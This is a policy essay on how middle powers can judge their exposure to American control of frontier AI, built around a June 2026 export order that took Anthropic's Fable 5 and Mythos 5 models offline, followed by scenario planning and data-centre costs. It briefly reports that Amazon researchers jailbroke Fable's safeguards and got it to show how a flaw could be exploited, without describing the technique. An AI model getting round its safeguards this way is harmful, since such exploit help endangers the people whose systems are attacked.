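In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, which comes close to a pure securitising move. The commission also proposed long-term government contracts for the leading AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI supplies. These measures would have been exceptional, but a year later Congress had not set up such a programme.

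When Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, his executive order described a race for global technology dominance and called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But he only ordered the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train models on the data and use them to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order did not include building AGI among its goals.

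The department had proposed a similar programme under Biden in 2024, so some version of the mission would probably have happened anyway. The order also provided no new money. At its peak, the original Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to roughly $120 billion a year today. Four American technology companies are together making capital investments of about six times that in 2026, so a president who wants faster AI development has little need to pay for it from the budget.

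### The renamed institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, so deregulation explains the change better than the race does. Both governments dropped the word "safety", but the British government adopted the language of security while the American government treated it with suspicion.

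Neither change was an exceptional measure, and both institutes kept testing models for much the same dangers. The new American name did not indicate that, a year later, CAISI would help decide whether the public could use a model.

### The order of June 2026

The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the June order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

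#### Before the order

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because the Pentagon wanted to use its models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A judge blocked parts of that designation in March, and the government appealed.

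Relations improved in April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company consulted the security agencies and gave access only to selected organisations. The administration later approved a list of 111 more, many of them abroad, but Anthropic then added about 50 others. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before the next release.

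That release came on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations, while the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round the safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June in a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

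#### The shutdown

Accounts of the next day differ. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat.

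Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. This included foreigners in the United States, other than permanent residents, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Herrera and Nolan report that it had no effective way to check its users' nationality. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

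The government seems to have wanted this result. Amodei phoned Lutnick that evening when he realised the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, an American official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

The order also affected users Washington did not want to punish. The NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model, was among them, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). British users lost access along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

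It is doubtful that the jailbreak justified any of this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to show how one flaw could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. An American official said the government had run its own tests before acting.

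#### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreigner was new.

Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence that applies to users from a short list of countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he restricted users from every country and did not explain how the models would serve military intelligence. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, two House members from each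 party asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the statute requires.

A deeper problem is that a user in London never receives the model, because the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

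The government could reply that foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so that access amounts to a transfer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests instead that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also have to prove that Anthropic's filters didn't work. He considers the government's authority plausible but doubts that it reaches this far.

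The administration had weakened its own legal position by rescinding the Diffusion Rule, which would have added model weights to the list of controlled items. Even that listing would have applied more naturally to theft or transfer of the weights than to a customer's questions to the model.

A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later. Because Anthropic complied and negotiated, the controls ended without a court ruling on whether such an order is legal. Anthropic publicly called the order unjustified, but it had little reason to fight a department whose approval it might need for its next model. Foreign customers therefore can't count on American courts to restore their access quickly.

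#### How the order ended

On 26 June, Commerce allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

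Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It offered the government expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos for cyber defence still had to wait, because Anthropic was coordinating with the government about when to readmit them.

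### How far Washington compelled OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model broadly on 9 July.

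Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company limited the preview at the government's request and that its partners' participation had been "shared with the government". It adds that such a process should not become the long-term default. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo seen by The Information. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

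A source told Axios that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the full release, but a White House official denied it (*Scoop*, 2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, pointing to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asks companies to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models and rules out mandatory licensing. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) says in one place that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI and in another that it "barred" the company from releasing the model publicly.

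"Barred" is probably too strong, since none of these accounts describes a legal order. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, so a government request would have been hard for OpenAI to refuse. A person familiar with the Anthropic case had predicted as much to Axios, calling the new arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime".

### What the June cases show about the framing

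The security framing came before the June order, and much of it came from Anthropic. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release and advertised the safeguards that made Fable suitable for the public. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, said that when companies describe their products as munitions, a government eventually takes them at their word.

The official reasons are less clear. Lutnick wrote about military intelligence and, as Gizmodo noted, did not mention cybersecurity, although the jailbreak was what had alarmed officials. One official had earlier told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anonymous sources said officials feared that a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos. These reasons are compatible, but each would justify a different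 restriction, and stopping a Chinese group, for example, did not require cutting off Britain.

The feud between Anthropic and the administration could also explain the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, though Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, and its new model was competitive with an earlier Mythos on one test of cyber abilities. OpenAI received a request and kept control of its launch date, at least formally, while Anthropic received an ultimatum and a threat of penalties. The feud therefore probably made the administration treat Anthropic more harshly. But the administration restricted OpenAI too, so it was probably also worried about cyberattacks.

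This worry was about misuse, and the race with China gave Washington a reason to lift the order. Critics argued that the order would drive away foreign researchers and investors and leave the United States behind. Several outlets described the reversal as a response to such criticism, but The Next Web warns that this is analysis, not the government's explanation. If the critics did influence the decision, security concerns about falling behind China helped to reverse an order issued over security concerns about misuse.

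In June 2026 the administration's policies treated allies no better than rivals, though foreign governments might expect a security policy to favour allies. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that the administration wanted to export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from America's best models. Chinese companies could apply for H200 chips because Nvidia had argued for months that selling them served American interests. Britain had no comparable advocate in the one day between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter.

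## Working out how exposed a country is

A government has to judge its exposure by what it depends on, not by how well it gets on with Washington, because even Britain lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, along with everyone else. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that advanced economies outside the race need a niche in AI-driven growth, a share of the benefits through compute and foreign policy, and access to the best foreign defences. Officials can check these needs more easily if they break them down into specific harms, each with something to measure.

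### Five harms and what to measure

A country can lose access to a model because of a government ban, a shortage of compute or an attack on data centres. When Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos, Washington objected partly because compute was short, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. During the US-Iran conflict that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Whatever the cause, a useful measure of exposure is how much longer it takes to replace a model than a service can manage without one. A port that can run on paper for three days but needs ten to install another model has a gap of seven days. The June order lasted 18 days, so an outage of that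 length is a fair test for any essential service.

The second harm is attack by people with better AI than the defenders have. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to over 40 unnamed organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that most decision-makers elsewhere lack the data, tools and contacts to prepare for what such models can do. Officials can measure how many days hospitals, banks and power companies take to fix a serious software flaw, and check whether the national cyber agency can test the newest models. They may not have long to do this, because 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* expects China to match dangerous American abilities about six months after they appear, and most Chinese companies publish their best models, which criminals can then run themselves.

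Lost income is harder to predict. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht worries about countries that lose jobs that AI can do and employers can move abroad, but don't adopt enough AI to make up for the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office worker earns $40,000 and pays $12,000 in tax, and that a foreign AI service does the same work for $5,000. If the employer is a local company, its profit rises by $35,000 and the government recovers $8,750 through a 25% profit tax. If the employer is abroad, as with an outsourced call centre, the government loses the whole $12,000. A finance ministry should therefore measure how much of its tax comes from office work for foreign clients. Forecasters disagree about how fast such losses would come, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes to different views of how quickly useful AI will spread through workplaces and create new jobs.

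Dependence also exposes a country to coercion, even if no supplier cuts it off. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* imagines a government that buys AI policing from a foreign consortium and later can't challenge the system without risking its financing, technical support and updates. For each essential system, an auditor should record which government could order the supplier to stop, how much it would cost to switch suppliers, and what that government would lose by giving the order.

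The last harm is a global accident. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and hit over 200,000 systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. A middle power can do little to make an accident in a foreign laboratory less likely. But it can work out how long a warning would take to arrive and how long it would then need to disconnect its hospitals and power grid, although knowing this would not help much against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

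### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much each harm matters depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sort the possibilities by the speed of frontier progress and by the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. They define one of their four scenarios, Chokepoint World, as fast progress with a large premium. The definitions of the other three can be inferred from their names.

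| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, extra compute brings dramatic gains, laboratories learn to stop distillation, and American export controls keep working. The American lead over China grows quickly. Models become so good at hacking and warfare that security agencies want to limit who has them, and the public loses access to the best ones. Winter-Levy advises some middle powers to find a place in the supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. Forethought more bluntly recommends helping the United States beat China and securing continued access to frontier AI and military technology in return, though it admits that securing this access is hard.

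The two variables suggest what a government should do in the other three scenarios. If progress is slow and the premium is large, the leader can still ration its models, but other countries have time to negotiate. A government should then try to get into the top tier by signing long contracts or making itself useful. Britain's AI Security Institute received Mythos early and published an evaluation of it, so technical competence may help a government get access.

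If AI progresses quickly and the best models are only slightly better than open ones, anyone, including criminals, could use strong AI without permission. The countries that reorganise their companies and ministries fastest would do best. Governments would gain little from bargaining for access, and would do better to spend the money on hardware to run open models, fixing software flaws, and supporting people who lose their jobs.

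If progress is slow and the premium is small, a country needs something like ordinary technology policy. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada put AI to work in farming, shipbuilding and healthcare instead of competing to build AGI. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* also describes adoption as the race in which middle powers can still lead. Both offer this as general advice, but it is safest when the premium is small, because a hospital system that relies on a foreign model and has no good substitute is more exposed than one that never adopted it.

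The premium also explains much of the disagreement about relying on American laboratories. Leicht thinks Europe has the data and industrial skills for AI in manufacturing but lacks frontier models of its own. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying European industry to American laboratories would lead to further capture. A close partnership may be worth some loss of independence if the premium is large, but if it is small, Europe would give up independence for something it could easily get without the partnership.

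### Three countries

The Netherlands, Canada and Kenya have very different bargaining assets. Kenya is a middle power only under a loose definition, but its case shows how the audit works for a country with little leverage. Public facts are enough only for a first sketch, because the times to failure have to come from ministries and companies.

The Netherlands has by far the strongest place in the supply chain because of ASML's lithography machines. The United States also has leverage over those machines, because their light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. Like the rest of the EU, the Netherlands has little compute. Its best way to get access to restricted models is probably through the EU. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after talks and that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its own cyber model. Attack is an obvious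 danger for a trading country, and the NotPetya malware stopped container terminals in Rotterdam in 2017. Coercion is also a danger. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions in 2025, although Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court.

Canada has AI companies and close allies but no comparable chokepoint. Cohere, in Toronto, trains its own models for business customers. In 2024 the federal government promised C$2 billion for compute, about what Amazon invests in two and a half days at its 2026 rate. Canada shares intelligence with the United States but also sent it roughly three-quarters of its goods exports in 2024. Its main exposure is coercion, because the US government could threaten Canada's AI and its trade together. Canada could use its energy and minerals to retaliate, but when Ontario put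 a 25% surcharge on electricity for three American states in March 2025, it suspended the surcharge a day later, after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium.

Kenya has little compute and no company that the chip industry needs. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre there. Kenya depends on both China and the United States, which gives it some protection against pressure from either. Huawei helped build Nairobi's police camera network, and the United States made Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency. Cheap open models suit those needs and make it less dangerous to be cut off by a supplier. Kenya's largest exposure may be lost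 income, because workers in Nairobi do call-centre work and data labelling for foreign companies, and AI can increasingly do both. Kenya also belongs, with the EU, Britain and Japan, to a network that shares information about AI risks. This could give it earlier warning of an accident, though Chatham House notes that the network was not designed for political action.

The sketch suggests these priorities:

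| Scenario | Netherlands | Canada | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Offer ASML's cooperation in return for guaranteed access, jointly with the EU | Tie access to energy, minerals and defence | Join other buyers; keep essential services able to run without frontier AI |
| Tiered Access | Negotiate a high tier through the EU | Negotiate a high tier through intelligence and defence ties | Ask for defensive cyber access; use open models for the rest |
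| Transform or Die | Retool industry and secure the ports quickly | Run open models at home; support displaced workers | Find replacements for outsourced office work |
| Adopt for Advantage | Spread AI through ordinary firms | Spread AI through ordinary firms | Spread cheap tools in local languages |

The three countries' priorities differ most in Chokepoint World, where what a country can withhold matters most, and are nearly the same in Adopt for Advantage. Kenya therefore has the most to gain from a small premium, while the Netherlands can cope with a large one.

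### What holds in all four scenarios

Every government needs a list of its dependencies, a tested fallback, faster repair of software flaws, and some staff who can evaluate AI models. These are cheap compared with data centres, and they make sense under any forecast of AI progress.

Winter-Levy and his colleagues also recommend leverage at supply-chain chokepoints, which they consider valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. This advice suits the Netherlands much better than Kenya, because a country without a chokepoint is unlikely to create one in time for a fast race. Taiwan's chip industry, one of their examples of a bet that paid off, grew out of investments made in the early 1980s. Even Kenya can follow the advice in the Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints*, which asks leaders to decide where they can build leverage, where they must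 rely on others, and where they need resilience. The institute also warns that trying to make everything at home limits a country's real influence.

Two popular choices fail in at least one of the four cases. Building a national frontier model would be a poor use of money if open models stayed nearly as good. Full alignment with one superpower takes away a country's freedom to choose and, as Chatham House points out, does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

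### Telling which scenario is arriving

Governments can follow both variables with public information, though none of the readings is precise.

| What to watch | Latest reading | What it suggests | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks that the best models can do (METR's time horizon) | At least 16 hours in May 2026; doubling every 89 days since 2024, by METR's January table | Fast progress | Mostly software tasks, at the edge of METR's range |
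| Lag of the best Chinese models | 6–7 months | A moderate premium | One writer puts it at 2–3 months |
| Lag if China could not follow closely behind American laboratories | 13–14 months | A larger premium if copying stops | Nobody can observe this directly |
| Who gets new models first | Selected partners, for Mythos and briefly for GPT-5.6 | Tiers for models that are good at hacking | Very few cases |
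| Whether Chinese companies publish their best models | Most do | A small premium for ordinary uses | They earn little from it and could stop |

The two longer lags come from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* They closely match the Institute for Progress estimate and may not be independent of it. The lower figure comes from an April opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. The last row may be the least stable because, according to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which gives them a reason to start charging for their best work.

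A lag in months is also a poor measure of the premium. Suppose that Chinese models trail American ones by six and a half months on METR's tasks. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, the Chinese models can handle tasks about half as long as the American models can. If it doubles every 89 days, they can handle tasks only about a fifth as long. Faster progress can therefore widen the premium even if the lag stays the same.

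The premium also varies by use. An open model may be nearly as good as the best one for advising farmers, but cyber tests of Kimi K3 showed a wide gap. A government could be in Chokepoint World for cyber defence and in Adopt for Advantage for farming, so it should read the indicators separately for each use. At the end of 2026, the indicators suggest fast progress and a premium that is moderate for most work but large for hacking.

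A slowdown in the United States could make the premium harder to see. ChinaTalk expects that if American laboratories held new models back for longer testing, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from, and the true gap between them would stay the same or widen. The best public models would then be well behind the best private ones, so a country that tested only public models would underestimate what it lacked.

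Governments should decide in advance which readings would change their spending. Canada, for instance, could commit to moving money from adoption to guaranteed access if China's lag exceeded 12 months in two half-yearly readings. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but without one a minister can always wait for another reading. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from a Canadian think tank, urges governments to start immediately with the most challenging scenarios, because there may be little time and the security risks are large.

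## Securing computing power

A government that keeps an open-weight model in reserve needs chips to run it. It can own the chips, let a foreign company install them in a data centre on its territory, or rent time on chips abroad. Politicians use "sovereign compute" loosely, so it helps to ask who could switch the chips off.

### Owning, hosting and renting

| | Owning | Hosting a foreign firm | Renting abroad |
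|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The government or a domestic company | A foreign company, on home soil | A foreign company, on foreign soil |
| Who can switch it off | The owner; Washington can block new chips | The company or its home government; the host, by cutting the power | The company, its home government, or the government where the data centre stands |
| Whose law applies | The owner's, plus American export rules on the chips | The host's and the company's home country's | Foreign law and the contract |
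| What it protects against | Losing a foreign cloud service | Losing all the tax and oversight to other countries | Attack or power failure at home |

A chip's owner has the most control over it, but American export rules still apply after the sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes those rules, issued guidance in May 2026 on transactions that need a licence. BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that, "until further notice from BIS", the guidance did not oblige them to stop using their chips. A later notice to stop would be a legal order, but it could not shut the chips down remotely. A government could defy the order and keep its chips running, but Washington would probably never license any more.

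A country that hosts a data centre gets less control than it may expect. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy point out in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that the host can tax and inspect the centre, make the operator work with local partners, and require some data to stay in the country. But it does not control the models trained there, and a model running there soon falls behind without its developer's updates. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Hosting Anthropic's models in Manchester would not have helped Britain in June 2026, because the American order restricted whom the company could serve, wherever its servers were.

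Renting computing power abroad gives a government the least control, but it is useful when domestic data centers are at risk. Ukraine changed its law shortly before the Russian invasion of 2022 so that ministries could move their data to foreign clouds. Estonia keeps copies of its main state databases in Luxembourg, under an agreement that protects the server room much as if it were an embassy. A government could negotiate similar terms for AI chips.

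Renting computing power is expensive for steady use. Epoch AI estimates that a large American cloud company spends about $8.5 million a year per megawatt to own and run an AI data centre, including the annual share of the cost of chips and buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 million a year per megawatt. If both figures are roughly right, customers pay nearly three times the owner's cost. A government would save less than this by owning a data centre, because it can't build as cheaply as Amazon and may leave many of its chips idle.

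### What $10 billion buys

Estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre in 2026 range from about $30 billion to $50 billion. The lowest, Bloomberg's estimate for a site in Texas, includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers, according to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports the highest, from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had an interest in giving a high figure because he was launching a product that promises to shorten delays.

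Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimates $47 billion per gigawatt for one using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks, according to 許 in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion when complete, with a capacity of 1,531 MW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

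| Cost per gigawatt | What $10 billion buys | Share of the largest operating site (1,037 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (Bloomberg) | 333 MW | 32% |
| $38 billion (Colossus 2) | 264 MW | 25% |
| $44 billion (Epoch AI) | 227 MW | 22% |
| $47 billion (Bernstein) | 213 MW | 21% |
| $50 billion (Huang) | 200 MW | 19% |

The estimates don't all measure a gigawatt in the same way, so small differences between them mean little. The largest site is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1,037 MW in November. In September the largest was Colossus 2, at about 946 MW. Microsoft plans to have 2,263 MW at one site in Wisconsin by 2028, about ten times the capacity that $10 billion buys at the price Epoch AI gives. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together will make $10 billion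 of capital investments about every five days in 2026.

The programme would also need another $1.1–2.3 billion a year just to stay the same size, because at Epoch AI's prices about $6.8 billion of the $10 billion goes on computing hardware, which companies replace every three to six years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for the 42 months it typically takes to open a large data centre in Germany, the largest site's computing power would rise 64-fold. Growth will probably be slower, since the largest site planned for 2028 has only about twice New Carlisle's electrical power, though newer chips also do more computing per watt.

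Speed matters more than subsidies for attracting foreign data centres. In the model used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre $543 million over its lifetime, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. They estimate that the time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The model assumes strong demand for compute, and electricity costs would matter more if the price of compute fell. Still, Canada or Kazakhstan may attract more data centres by providing power soon than by providing it cheaply.

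### Training a model and running one

To train a frontier model, a laboratory needs a huge number of chips working together on one job, at one site or several closely linked ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 MW as "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". The 227 MW in the example is close to what OpenAI had in Abilene, Texas, in December 2025, when it ran about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on just over 200 MW. By November 2026 Abilene had about 824 MW. A $10 billion national programme could train a respectable model, but it would already be at least a year behind the frontier when it was approved, and further behind when it opened.

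Running a finished model is much easier to plan for. The work can be split between smaller sites, and the government can add chips as use grows. On Bernstein's figures, $10 billion buys about 54,000 chips, in 757 racks of 72. In a country with 500,000 civil servants and 20 million workers, that is one chip for every nine civil servants, or one for about every 370 workers. Each chip can serve many people at once, so this would be generous for a government and probably adequate for a country where office workers occasionally ask a chatbot questions. It might not be enough if companies ran agents for hours at a time.

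The size of a national programme should depend on its purpose. A government that wants to keep hospitals and tax offices running during a cut-off needs far fewer chips than one that wants to compete with OpenAI. A programme sized between the two may be too small to compete but larger than those services need.

### What countries have built

Most national programmes are still much larger on paper than in operation.

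| Programme | Money | Chips or power | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to €10 billion of public money; at least €20 billion private | Up to seven "gigafactories" | Tender opened 30 July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | £225 million for Isambard-AI; £750 million promised for a supercomputer in Edinburgh | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI | Isambard-AI in full operation since July 2025 |
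| Canada | C$2 billion promised in 2024 | No single target | C$240 million committed to Cohere |
| South Korea | 1.46 trillion won in 2025 | About 13,000 chips; 50,000 for the government in a later Nvidia deal | No large cluster publicly known by June 2026 |
| India | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years | About 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Available to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices |
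| UAE | Mostly company and state-backed investment | 5,000 MW planned in Abu Dhabi | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Up to $10 billion | A "data centre valley" | Investment deal signed in 2026 |

The EU has the most ambitious public programme of these and one of the slowest. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, but a year later no construction had begun. Brookings notes that the public commitment is now lower than the €20 billion the Commission first hoped to provide. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the full €30 billion would buy about 800 MW, less than New Carlisle has now. Divided among seven sites, that is about 114 MW each, which would help European companies that need to run models, but each site would be too small to train a frontier model. EU governments prefer several sites partly because each wants the jobs.

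Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is a publicly funded supercomputer for researchers. Canada has also spent public money on computing power, but an American company, CoreWeave, was to build and run the first data centre it supported for Cohere. India's government pays private Indian providers, which own most of the chips in its programme, to offer access to them cheaply. This let the government start quickly and leaves the providers with the risk that the chips become obsolete.

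American export licences and war have been the main limits on building computing power in the Gulf. The UAE is hosting Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and other American companies that is due to use 1,000 MW of the Abu Dhabi site. In November 2025 Washington approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. War with Iran followed, and Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, one estimate is that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold. In their model, a long war moves the UAE from first to sixth among ten countries ranked as places to build data centres.

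Kazakhstan's deal, which Business Standard says involves Nvidia, is worth $10 billion, the same amount as in the example. If the investors spent all of it on one site, they would get about 227 MW at Epoch AI's price. That would be a large project for a country of about 21 million people, but Kazakhstan would depend on American licences for the chips while belonging to China's AI organisation.

### American rules for buyers and hosts

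#### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the UAE among the countries in the middle tier. Each country in that tier had a basic ceiling of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. A $10 billion programme would have needed special permission, since that sum buys about 314,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's cost per unit.

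The rule made it easier for middle-tier countries to host foreign-owned data centres than to build their own. A company from the middle tier could get permission to exceed the ceiling if it passed strict security checks, but only for data centres in specified locations. An American or allied company could get a single authorisation to build in most of the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Amazon might therefore have found it easier to build in Poland than a Polish company would have.

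Most of the rule never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), and the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. This removed the ceilings, but the Gulf states, Kazakhstan and many others still needed licences under older rules. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) lists a July 2026 announcement by the Commerce Department easing the controls on the UAE. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November.

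#### The American AI exports programme

Trump's July 2025 order set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of American AI technology for particular countries. Each proposal must say who would build, own and operate the data centres. Packages that the Commerce Department selects can get American government loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support, but must still comply with export controls.

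A country without much capital could get a data centre sooner by accepting a package from one foreign supplier group. It would then depend on that group for everything from the chips to the software in its tax offices, and a dispute about one part could affect the rest. Before accepting, the country should get a separate price for each part and check that the data centre can run models from other developers.

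#### The rule of November 2026

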